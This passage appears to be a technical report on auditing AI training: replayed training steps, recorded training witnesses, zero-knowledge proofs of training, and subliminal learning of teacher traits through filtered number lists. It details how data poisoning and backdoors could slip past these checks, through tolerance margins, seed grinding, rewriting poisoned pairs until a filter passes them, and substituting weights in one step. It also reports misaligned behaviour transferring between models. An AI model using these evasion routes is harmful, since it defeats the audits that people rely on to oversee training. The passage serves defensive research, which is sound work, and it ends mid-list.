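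The second attack needed far more poisoned data and barely worked as a backdoor, because the trigger made little difference. With 75% of the batch poisoned, Llama complied with 58.9% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 56.5% of those that didn't, so an ordinary safety test would have caught the change.

The method also exposed a trainer who secretly ran extra steps before the reported one. On the smallest Qwen model, three hidden steps raised the distance to more than three times that of a single poisoned step, whatever the poison rate. When the auditor repeated several steps together instead of one at a time, the frozen early layers fell further behind the trainer's and the check became less reliable.

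These results are promising but incomplete. Seddik and colleagues report how far the distances rose, but not how many attacks their limit caught or how often it flagged honest steps. The lowest poison rate they tested was 10% of a batch, and one poisoned pair in a batch of 100 would be much harder to detect. The method also needs the trainer and the auditor to use the same hardware, and it doesn't suit LoRA, which normally doesn't update the last layer.

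The method detects a batch that differs from the declared one, although the paper presents it as backdoor detection. If the poisoned pairs are already in July's certified dataset, the auditor trains on them too and gets the same weights.

### Training Witnesses

Both earlier methods need someone to store or receive large saved versions. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace most of these with a short summary of the weights, which they call a sketch. A recording program runs next to the training program and does the following at every step:

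1. Before the step, it records a sketch of the weights, hashes of the batch, and a hash of the optimiser's state. (The optimiser is the rule that turns each batch into weight adjustments, and its state usually includes running averages from earlier batches.)
2. After the step, it records the new sketch and the new hash of the optimiser's state.
3. It computes a random number from these records, which gives the step a 1% chance of a replay.
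4. For a replay, it restores the earlier state and runs the declared step again. It compares the sketches, the complete optimiser states, and one randomly chosen weight.

The recorder streams the records to a verifier as a signed chain. The replay runs on the trainer's own machine, so the verifier doesn't need powerful hardware.

The sketch multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a few fixed lists of random numbers. Suppose a row has three weights, (3, 6, 9), and there is one list, (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The sketch is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. If someone changes only the second weight to 9, the sketch becomes 13. To keep it at 11, they have to change at least two weights, for example to (5, 5, 9). With 20 lists, a change that leaves the sketch the same has to alter at least 21 weights in the row, so the random comparison of a single weight is more likely to find it.

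#### What it guarantees

Training on an undeclared batch should also change the optimiser's running averages, so replaying that step would reveal it. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, the probability that none of *k* false steps is replayed is 0.99^*k*. This is 0.7% for 500 false steps, but 61% for 50. An attacker who puts 500 poisoned pairs into 50 batches would therefore usually go undetected, unless the company replayed more than 1% of the steps.

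The formal guarantee is weaker, because it also covers someone who edits the weights directly without changing the optimiser's state. In a model with 2 billion weights, the chance of detecting a change to 21 weights that preserves the sketch could be as low as 1 in 10 billion per step. Changing so few weights seems unlikely to plant a useful backdoor, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

The experiments are more encouraging. Replaying 1% of the training steps of a 100-million-parameter model, the system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in the amounts that earlier research found effective for poisoning. It detected additions better than Choi and colleagues' method. However, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly through the run, which is the easiest case to catch. They also tried to alter a finished model's behaviour on chosen texts while keeping its sketch the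 same, but the sketch revealed every attempt shown in their plots.

All of this depends on the recorder, which runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't alter it or extract its secrets. Their main test of this assumption was to ask an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a record. The agent failed after eight hours, but they acknowledge that this was not a full security audit. A cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly would be safer but slower.

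The verifier must also treat an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a trainer with 300 false steps could keep restarting until it passed, which would happen about once in 20 tries.

#### Showing that the run did not use certain data

A Merkle tree can prove that a pair is absent from July's dataset, but training might have used the pair anyway. Liu and Sharma's system can support the stronger claim that training didn't use the pair, because it records the data each step used. It slides a fixed-length window over each batch and hashes the tokens inside.

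Suppose the window covers three tokens and the tokens are numbered 4, 1, 7 and 2. A toy hash could treat each window as a three-digit number and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The first window, 417, gives 29, and the second, 172, gives 75. To check whether the run used a certain text, a verifier hashes the text's windows the same way and looks for the results in the record. If they don't appear, no recorded step contained that text.

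This claim doesn't cover passages shorter than the window, and like a Merkle proof, it doesn't cover paraphrases. It is also only as strong as the evidence that there were no unrecorded steps. Anyone who can read the hashes can test whether a text they already have was in the training data, which could be a problem for a company that trains on confidential support tickets.

With the recorder, training a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. That was the largest model tested, about a quarter the size of the company's 8-billion-parameter assistant. The record is large, but the verifier can check it as it arrives without storing all of it.

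### Rounding errors and the tolerance

The rounding differences that can change regenerated text also affect training, so a repeated step rarely gives exactly the same weights, and each error carries over into later steps. Jia and colleagues measured this by training image networks twice from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the difference after one step was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. After the whole run of 78,000 steps, it was 95.5%. Repeating an entire run is therefore both expensive and a poor check, since an honest copy can end up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model.

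Forcing the software to use more predictable operations reduced the 95.5% to 56.9%, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It didn't help a larger network at all. These settings also work only within one type of GPU. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different GPU types can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

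The auditor therefore has to allow some difference. *OVIG*, which compares gradients (the adjustments computed from each batch), sets its limit by measuring harmless variation. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the reported and repeated weights by the distance that the weights moved during the segment. Suppose a segment moves the weights by 2 units and honest repeats differ by up to 0.02, or 1%. An auditor who sets the limit at 1.5% will accept differences of up to 0.03.

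A dishonest trainer could use this margin in every segment. Over 100 segments, pushes of 0.03 in the same direction could move the weights by up to 3 units, which is more than honest training moves them in one segment, although later training might undo some of it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the weights could plant a backdoor without their method detecting it.

The auditor could check whether the discrepancies in the re-runs consistently point in one direction, much as one would use a cumulative-sum chart for monthly updates. Rounding errors should mostly cancel out, so ten independent errors of 0.02 would add up to about 0.06, while ten deliberate pushes of 0.03 in the same direction would add up to 0.3.

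A better solution is to make the calculations match exactly, so that the auditor can set the tolerance to zero. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library, RepOps, that performs common operations in the same order on any hardware. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues instead worked out how Nvidia's GPUs round and order their additions, so that an ordinary processor can reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly. This worked on all three generations of GPU they tested. Matrix multiplications make up most of the work in training, but an exact repeat needs the remaining operations to match too.

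Even an exact repeat requires access to the data. Choi and colleagues require the auditor to have the training examples, the weights and the code, and suggest doing the audit on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. A company that won't disclose this material would need a zero-knowledge proof of training.

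## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the software company could convince an outside auditor that July's assistant came from July's certified dataset without showing the auditor any training pairs or weights. The company publishes the training program and three short values: the dataset's Merkle root, the hash of the pre-trained model it started from, and the hash of the finished assistant. It then proves this statement:

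*The trainer knows a dataset D, initial weights W₀ and random choices r such that D has the published root, W₀ has the published starting hash, and the released weights equal Train(W₀, D, r).*

The random choices r include the order of the pairs and any other random numbers that the program uses.

The proof must show that the prover knows a dataset matching the Merkle root, because a proof that one exists would establish very little. A Merkle root is only 256 bits long, so an enormous number of possible datasets share each root, although nobody can find a second one in practice. Formal definitions therefore require that only someone who holds a matching dataset can produce a valid proof, except with negligible probability.

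The auditor also has to compare the published hash with the model that the company's servers run. Otherwise, the company could prove that it trained one model and release another.

### One training step as equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers and with equations built from additions and multiplications. Consider a model with a single weight w, which predicts y by multiplying an input x by w. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (wx − y)x, and a step with learning rate η gives

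w′ = w − η(wx − y)x

Suppose w = 2, x = 1.3, y = 4 and η = 0.1. The prediction is 2.6, the error is −1.4 and the gradient is −1.82, so the new weight is 2.182.

To get whole numbers, the trainer multiplies every value by ten, which gives w = 20, x = 13, y = 40 and η = 1. Each product is then ten times too large, so the trainer divides it by ten, rounds, and records the remainder m:

| Quantity | Equation | Values |
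|---|---|---|
| Prediction p | wx = 10p + m₁ | 20 × 13 = 10 × 26 + 0 |
| Error e | e = p − y | −14 = 26 − 40 |
| Gradient g | ex = 10g + m₂ | −14 × 13 = 10 × (−18) − 2 |
| Adjustment s | ηg = 10s + m₃ | 1 × (−18) = 10 × (−2) + 2 |
| New weight w′ | w′ = w − s | 22 = 20 − (−2) |

The new weight is 22, which stands for 2.2. Real systems round much more finely. By default, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* keeps 14 binary digits after the point, so its values are about 0.00006 apart.

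The trainer must also prove that every remainder is between −5 and 5. Without that check, a dishonest trainer could set s to −50 and m₃ to 482. The fourth equation would still hold, because 10 × (−50) + 482 = −18, but the new weight would be 70, or 7.0.

To check the equations without seeing the numbers, the verifier relies on commitments and a random challenge. The trainer commits to all the values and subtracts the right side of each equation from the left, which should give five zeros, d₁ to d₅. The verifier then picks a random number z, and the trainer proves that

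d₁ + d₂z + d₃z² + d₄z³ + d₅z⁴ = 0

If even one of the differences isn't zero, at most four values of z satisfy this equation. Since there are about 2²⁵⁵ possible values, a false step almost never passes. The trainer usually computes z by hashing the commitments, so no verifier has to be present. A dishonest trainer could keep changing the commitments to get a new z, but would need far too many attempts to succeed.

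A language model's training step has the same structure but far more multiplications. Functions such as exponentials don't reduce neatly to additions and multiplications, so the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

### Combining the steps into one proof

Each step's proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the step. Checking a proof is a computation, so the trainer can turn the check into equations too. The trainer can then produce a new proof that the proofs for steps 1 and 2 are valid and that step 2 started from the weights step 1 produced. This new proof replaces the other two. Repeatedly combining proofs in pairs reduces 10,000 of them to one after 14 rounds.

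A related technique combines the equations before proving them. HyperNova, for example, multiplies one set of equations by a random number and adds it to another. The combined set has a solution only if both original sets do, apart from a tiny probability of error. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses HyperNova for a different kind of provenance proof.

The trainer does nearly all the work and has to keep the intermediate values, prove every step and combine the proofs. The verifier checks one short proof against the published values and looks up the dataset's root in the public log.

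### What the working systems have proved

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves that a model was trained by ordinary gradient descent on a committed dataset. The size of the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Kaizen's largest test was on an image network with 10 million weights.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, from October 2025, is closer to what the software company needs. Its proofs cover LoRA fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights frozen. The trainer can publish the seed that determines each batch, so that anyone can work out which examples were used. Alternatively, the trainer can keep the choice secret and prove only that every example belongs to the dataset. Rounding and approximation raised the models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 2%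 to 3%.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to differentially private training, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one person. For each example, the program computes the gradient and shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit C. It then averages the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. A dishonest trainer might leave out the noise to get a more accurate model, so VeriDP includes the noise in the proof. Each step's proof also confirms the previous one and carries the dataset's root forward, so the trainer can't switch datasets during training.

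All the figures in this table are measurements reported by the developers:

| System | What it proves | Largest test | Proving time | Final proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Gradient descent on a committed dataset | Image network, 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step of 16 images | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* | LoRA fine-tuning, within stated tolerances | Rank-16 LoRA add-ons, 2,048-token texts | 17 to 31 s per step | 4 to 6 MB | Under 0.2 s |
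| VeriDP | Differentially private training | Image network, 11.2 million weights | 86 minutes for 20 batches | 4 KB | 0.005 s |

The proving times aren't directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different computations. VeriDP, for example, ran on a single core of a laptop processor. Its batches seem to have contained 32 images, so proving one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take nearly five days at the measured speed.

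Proving July's 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four days at the speed reported for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, if the company's steps were about the same size as the paper's. This estimate may be too low, because the paper's formula for the computation a proof requires counts only the trainable weights and the attention calculations. An add-on's gradients also depend on calculations that use the frozen weights, so a complete proof has to cover those too.

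VeriDP has a similar gap between its design and its tests. The protocol requires proof that the gradients are correct, but the paper lists only four proofs per batch in its experiments, which cover shrinking the gradients, averaging them, adding noise and updating the weights. If no other proof covers how the gradients were computed, a trainer could replace them with numbers that push the model towards a backdoor. The measured times may therefore leave out a slow part of the proof.

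### ZKPROV's weaker claim

ZKPROV avoids most of this computation because it doesn't prove the training steps. Suppose a doctor asks a model about the survival of a hospital's breast cancer patients and wants evidence that the answer comes from a model trained on the hospital's records. In ZKPROV, an authority signs information about the approved dataset, the model's owner commits to the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof links both to the answer. Namazi and colleagues report that generating a proof takes less than a second.

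They describe their guarantee as a statistical one that the model couldn't have reached its final state without exposure to the claimed data, and say the method works regardless of how the model was trained. Even if that guarantee holds, the model could also have been trained on other data. A model trained on all the hospital's records and 500 poisoned pairs would still meet the guarantee.

This makes ZKPROV more useful for showing that a model is connected to an approved source than for detecting an insider who adds data. The paper sometimes makes the stronger claim that the answer could only have come from a model trained on approved data. The trainer would have to account for the steps that produced the weights to establish that no other data affected them.

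### What a dishonest trainer could still do

Even a complete proof leaves a dishonest trainer several options. It does not detect poison that was already in the certified dataset or the pre-trained model, and neither does an audit that repeats training steps.

The trainer could also try many random seeds and release the most useful result, because the basic statement only requires that some r produced the weights.

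VeriDP tries to prevent this by combining a secret number with a hash of the run's name, the step, the dataset's root and the trainer's commitment to the secret number. But the trainer can still try many secret numbers privately before publishing a commitment. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest logging the commitment before training and adding a random number from an outside source. Both measures help, as long as the outside number appears after the commitment.

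Tolerances give the trainer another way to manipulate the model, because small changes in one direction add up. The one-weight example allows only one correctly rounded result, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* accepts any new weight that is close enough to the calculated value. With a tolerance of 0.00006, a trainer could move a weight by 0.6 over 10,000 steps, a large change for most language model weights. The paper acknowledges that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee.

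Finally, the training program itself may be malicious. A program could reward the model for recommending that customers switch off logging, and the proof would still show that the trainer followed it. So somebody has to read the program, which is a problem for schemes that also keep it secret.

### A proposal for the largest models

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design for zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They mainly want to help governments enforce rules and agreements about AI training, such as a limit on computing power. They estimate that the design would slow training by 2% to 10%. An earlier estimate, based on existing proof methods, was that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

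Their design saves most of this cost by proving only random parts of the run:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes one hash that commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. The trainer proves one complete step on examples that the auditor picks at random, which ties the commitment to a real computation.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. The trainer publishes the hashes as a chain.
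4. The auditor attaches devices to the network cables between machines. These devices hash the traffic, so the trainer can't simply invent a consistent set of records.
5. When the chain is complete, the auditor signs it and reveals a secret seed, fixed in advance, that selects which parts to check.
6. The trainer repeats the selected calculations and proves that the results match the published hashes and the network records.

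The auditor checks 4,605 random entries in each selected matrix multiplication. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. For a 405-billion-parameter model, sampling reduces the number of equations per training step from 5.5 × 10¹⁸ to 2.6 × 10¹³.

The proof also follows the GPU's arithmetic. It splits every number into its sign, exponent and digits, and its equations reproduce the GPU's rounding. This avoids the tolerance problem, but the GPUs must give exactly the same result whenever the trainer repeats a step.

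#### What the researchers have measured

So far, the researchers have measured only one part of the headline cost end to end, that of making the GPUs' calculations repeatable.

| Quantity | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from repeatable calculations | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5% to 1.5% | Projected |
| Proof of one full step, 405 billion parameters | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Projected |
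| Combined proof size | 200 KB | Projected |
| Proofs for a mix of audits | 0.33% of a $100 million training budget | Projected |

The measured slowdown was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with texts of 8,192 tokens, so longer texts might push the total slowdown above 10%. The test also didn't split individual layers across GPUs, which large training runs often do. Existing ways of making the communication between those GPUs repeatable lose at least 64% of its bandwidth, although the researchers expect a custom program to avoid most of the loss.

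The zero-knowledge proof is the protocol's biggest uncertainty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that nobody has produced one for a language model's full backward pass (the gradient computation) in the GPU's native arithmetic. The closest system in their survey, VeriLoRA, uses simplified arithmetic and takes about 250 seconds to prove one LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model. They set a modest first target of a million parameters and acknowledge that failure could force them to redesign the protocol. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable prototype is about three years away.

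#### How much the samples would catch

The 0.33% budget covers only ten full-step proofs, along with thousands of narrower checks. If 1% of the steps were false, ten full-step proofs on randomly chosen steps would have about a 10% chance of finding one. A thousand such proofs would almost certainly find one, but they would cost around $14 million, or 14% of the training budget.

Undeclared data takes less computation to find, because the auditor can check random inputs against the dataset's root without proving a whole step. If 1% of the inputs are undeclared, about 460 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

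An attacker who changes only one step is much harder to catch. The researchers estimate the chance of detection as roughly the number of sampled steps divided by the total, which is 1% for 1,000 checks in a run of 100,000 steps. The attacker could train a backdoored model elsewhere and substitute its weights in one step near the end. The auditor could always check the last few steps, but the attacker could then choose an earlier one.

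#### What the auditor has to trust

The auditor has to trust that the network devices work correctly and that the trainer hasn't compromised them. A cheaper version uses smart network cards that the trainer may already own, but the auditor then has to trust the cards' maker and firmware. Neither version can monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine.

Storage also limits what the auditor can check. The trainer would keep the last 100 versions of the weights, which take up 81 terabytes. To check any step after the run ends, the trainer would need either all 100,000 versions, which take up 81 petabytes, or enough saved checkpoints to recreate them exactly. A trainer who can't produce a selected value must fail the audit, since otherwise a trainer could pass by losing the evidence.

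The base design keeps the training procedure secret, so the auditor learns that the trainer followed the declared procedure but can't inspect it for malicious instructions. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This leaves out much of the current training at the leading companies.

### Proving facts about the data

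The company can also prove facts about July's dataset without revealing it, such as that every pair passed a filter for dangerous advice. To do this, it commits to the dataset, turns the filter into equations, and proves that each committed pair gets a passing score.

Running a large filter inside a proof is expensive, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest testing a random sample. If the filter flags a share *s* of *n* random records, Hoeffding's inequality gives

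probability that the true share exceeds *s* + *t* by chance ≤ e^(−2*nt*²)

The company needs about 15,000 records to show with 95% confidence that the true share is at most one percentage point higher than in the sample. If the filter flags nothing, 300 records are enough to show that the share is below about 1%, by the same calculation as for rare behaviours.

To prove that no record came from a banned source, the company can use the source labels in the Merkle leaves. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* proves that training stayed within a quota for each category, and a quota of zero amounts to a ban:

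| Source on the label | Examples used in training | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 42,000 | 45,000 |
| Approved contractor | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Banned website | 0 | 0 |

The company can prove that all three counts are within their quotas without revealing which examples it used. However, the proof would still be valid if the contractor had copied pairs from the banned website and labelled them as its own.

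Two organisations can also find out how much their private datasets overlap. A customer might want to know whether its confidential test questions are in July's training data. Both sides turn each record into a number by hashing it, and each chooses a secret exponent. Suppose a shared record becomes 3, the secret exponents are 5 and 7, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

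- The company computes 3⁵, which leaves 13. The customer then computes 13⁷, which leaves 9.
- The customer computes 3⁷, which leaves 2. The company then computes 2⁵, which also leaves 9.

Identical records end up with the same number whichever side starts. If both sides shuffle their lists, they can count the matches without learning which records match. Neither side can practically work backwards to the other's records if the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Each side also has to prove that its numbers came from its committed dataset. Otherwise, the company could leave out test questions it had trained on, or the customer could add guessed records to learn whether the company had them. Like other comparisons of hashes, the method finds only exact copies.

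### A valid proof of a bad filter

A proof can show that every pair passed a filter, but not that the filter works well. Suppose the filter rejects pairs containing the phrase "switch off logging". A pair that recommends "reducing audit output to zero" would pass, and the company could truthfully prove that it did. The company could also produce valid proofs using a filter that accepts everything.

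A filter's average accuracy can also be misleading when an attacker can test examples against it. Suppose the company's filter blocks 95% of poisoned pairs. If an insider adds 500 poisoned pairs without testing them, about 25 get through. If the filter is public, the insider can keep rewriting each pair until it passes. At a 5% chance per attempt, this takes about 20 attempts per pair, or 10,000 for all 500. The final dataset contains all 500 poisoned pairs, and the company can prove that each one passed the filter.

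Keeping the filter secret makes such testing harder for outsiders, although an insider may still have access. The company could commit to the secret filter and prove that it used that one, but the auditor couldn't judge whether the filter was any good. An independent tester could run the filter on poisoned examples that the company hasn't seen and publish the detection rate with the filter's hash. The auditor would then know how well the filter did on those examples, but an attacker's examples could be quite different.

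## Traits passed on through harmless-looking generated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that contains nothing suspicious, so a filter that looks for suspicious content will not reject the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026.

### The number experiment

Later researchers have mostly followed the original procedure. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, carry it out as follows:

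1. They give the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, so no word about cats gets through.
4. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instructions about cats.
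5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

As a control, researchers train another student on numbers from a teacher with neutral instructions. This separates the effect of the trait from the effect of training on lists of numbers.

The size of the effect varies a lot. With Qwen2.5-7B and its usual system prompt, Nief and colleagues raised the share of "wolf" answers from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best setting, but could not transfer a preference for dolphins at all. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B students named the target animal almost every time.

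Besides a harmless liking for wolves, Cloud and colleagues passed on misaligned behaviour through a teacher's step-by-step solutions to maths problems. They could not detect the hidden traits by having language models judge the data or by showing the data to a model as examples in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, so the student was probably not just learning which numbers the teacher used most often.

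### Why a training step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

A model with two weights shows why. It multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the results. Suppose the student's weights are (0, 0), and the teacher's moved to (1, 2) when it acquired a trait. On the input (3, −1), the teacher's output is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, while the student's is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 1 × (3, −1) = (0.3, −0.1). The squared distance between the student's weights and the teacher's falls from 5 to 4.9.

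In general, if d is the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, x the input and η the learning rate, the step is η(x·d)x. Its overlap with d is

η(x·d)²

This can be zero but never negative, because it is a square. The input doesn't need to have anything to do with the trait.

The shared starting point matters because it means d contains only what the teacher has learned since. If the student started from (40, −7) instead, most of d would be unrelated to the trait, and small steps towards the teacher might never reproduce it.

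However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that every trait transfers. In the example, the second weight moved from 0 to −0.1, away from the teacher's value of 2. If the trait depended on that weight, this step would have weakened it. A second step, on the input (1, 1), brings the student to (0.58, 0.18), so both weights have now moved from their starting values toward the teacher's.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher language model a trait by adding a known list of numbers to its activations, and let the student learn only a list of the same kind. One training step recovered the teacher's list poorly. After many steps, students trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every token recovered it almost perfectly from a few hundred examples. Students trained only on the tokens the teacher had picked did clearly worse, even with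 tens of thousands of examples. A small dataset therefore already contained the trait, and larger ones mainly averaged out the randomness of sampling. A developer who trains on a teacher's full probabilities might pass on its traits with far less data, although training a whole model is harder than recovering one list.

### Why the data passes every check

If July's dataset carried a trait in this way, its hash would still match the published one and its signature would be valid. A replay with the declared teacher would reproduce the text, every pair would pass the filter, and an auditor who repeated the training would get the same weights. These results would all be correct, because nobody had altered the data or lied about its origin.

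In the number experiment, a generation record would reveal the teacher's trait because it would include the system prompt about cats. But Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that acquired their trait through fine-tuning. For those teachers, the record would contain only a hash of the weights, which doesn't reveal the trait.

Stricter filters don't solve the problem either. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had teacher models continue lists of people's names, then asked GPT-4.1 to remove every list with even a subtle reference to the teacher's favourite animal. For lions, this cut 24,857 lists to 5,590 and removed names such as Lionel and Leo. Lists of names still passed on all nine animal preferences they tried.

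The software company happens to have some protection because its teacher is a larger model that doesn't share the assistant's base model. It would lose that protection if it trained the assistant on the assistant's own earlier answers. A different base model is not a complete defence. *Phantom Transfer*, a February 2026 study, found poisoned generated data that survived eleven data-level defences and affected students from other model families.

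### Which tokens carry the trait

Zur and colleagues attribute the effect to "token entanglement". A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from only a few thousand activations, so raising one token's score also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens. If "owl" and "087" are linked, a teacher with a preference for owls writes "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" also becomes more likely to say "owl". Zur and colleagues found pairs of animals and numbers that raised each other's scores.

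Token entanglement is probably a minor part of the explanation. Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that weren't entangled, and the trait still transferred. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that entanglement contributes in the number experiment but isn't the main cause. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that researchers use "link" in several senses. For example, an animal and a number might often appear together in a model's output without either one controlling the other.

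Schrodi and colleagues instead point to "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. After "412", a teacher that prefers cats might write "7" and one that prefers dogs might write "3", while the rest of their lists are identical. When training ignored the divergence tokens, most of the effect disappeared.

An independent test supports this. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) found that about 10% of the tokens were divergence tokens. In most of the nine combinations of model and animal they tested, these were the best guide to which tokens carried the trait. Finding divergence tokens requires other teacher models with different preferences, so the researchers also tried methods that estimate each token's influence from gradients.

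The best of these methods sometimes worked very well. For one Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the top-ranked 10% of tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset, but the ranking was much less informative for elephants. Removing whole examples was even less reliable and had almost no effect on most traits in the largest model. The gradient methods also need sample answers that show the trait, so a defender has to know which trait to look for.

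### A direction in the activations

Divergence tokens show where the trait is in the data but not how it gets into the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the teacher's system prompt has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed steering vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers by adding a similar vector to its own.

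To find the teacher's vector, they averaged its activations over many prompts, with and without the instructions about the animal, and subtracted one average from the other. Their evidence comes from both ends of the process:

- When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait, although the teacher still had its instructions.
- When they added the vector to a model with no such instructions, the numbers it wrote passed on the preference.
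- Fine-tuning gave the student a vector that pointed in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

This account also implies that students shouldn't learn a trait from a teacher's data if steering an ordinary model by adding the teacher's vector doesn't produce that trait. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals with Qwen2.5-7B and found a correlation of 0.75 between how strongly steering produced the trait and how strongly students learned it. For four of the animals, steering couldn't produce the trait at all, and students didn't learn it either.

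Hadley and Gultepe partly disagree with Blank. Their students imitated a steering vector if the teacher had been steered, but not if it had been given a system prompt. But the two teams measured different things. Hadley and Gultepe compared students with a vector for the animal itself, obtained by asking a model to talk about various animals. A student could have learned the vector for Blank's system prompt without resembling the animal vector. Hadley and Gultepe's failure to train a single vector directly on data from prompted teachers is harder to explain. The two teams also used different models, so both results may be correct.

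In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the model that served as both teacher and student. The shift in preferences became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Noise should have weakened the effect if the trait passed through meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine. The result suggests that the trait passes mostly through accidental connections in the weights, which would explain why people and language models can't detect it in the data.

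### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Nief and colleagues call the effect an artefact of LoRA. The rank of a LoRA add-on limits how many independent directions it can change in each weight matrix. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models trained this way. This may be because a small add-on can match the teacher's numbers most easily by taking on the teacher's preference, while a larger one can learn the pattern of numbers directly.

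The effect also occurs without LoRA, however, so "artefact" is too strong a word. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained students without LoRA by changing only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This strengthened the effect, and it worked even in two Llama models that had barely responded to the usual method. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, the model in which Hadley and Gultepe measured almost 100%. So if a trait fails to transfer under one training method, that is weak evidence that the model is immune.

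The effect also depends on the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves, with the LoRA rank fixed at 32.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's usual prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | **50.4%** | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | **16.0%** | 18.8% |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | **95.7%** |

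Students trained with a prompt showed a strong preference only when they saw the same prompt again. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to how the students processed the word "Qwen" in the usual prompt. Most of the preference came back when the add-on was active only at that word, and it nearly vanished when the add-on was active everywhere except that word.

This fragility doesn't protect the software company much, because companies often use the same system prompt in training and deployment. The prompt then works like a trigger that is always present for customers. An auditor who tests the model without a system prompt, or with a new one, could miss the problem.

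### Recovering the trait from the data

Hu and colleagues try to find the trait before anyone trains a student. If a model wrote the data under a certain system prompt, the same model should predict the data best when it has that prompt again. For any prompt s, the average loss is

loss(s) = a constant + the difference between the model's predictions under s and under the true prompt

The difference is never negative, and it is zero when s is the true prompt. Searching for the prompt with the lowest loss should therefore lead back to the teacher's instructions. Their method, SALVE, does this in three steps:

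1. It puts 128 lists of numbers where the system prompt would normally go, and adjusts them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns these numbers into readable sentences.
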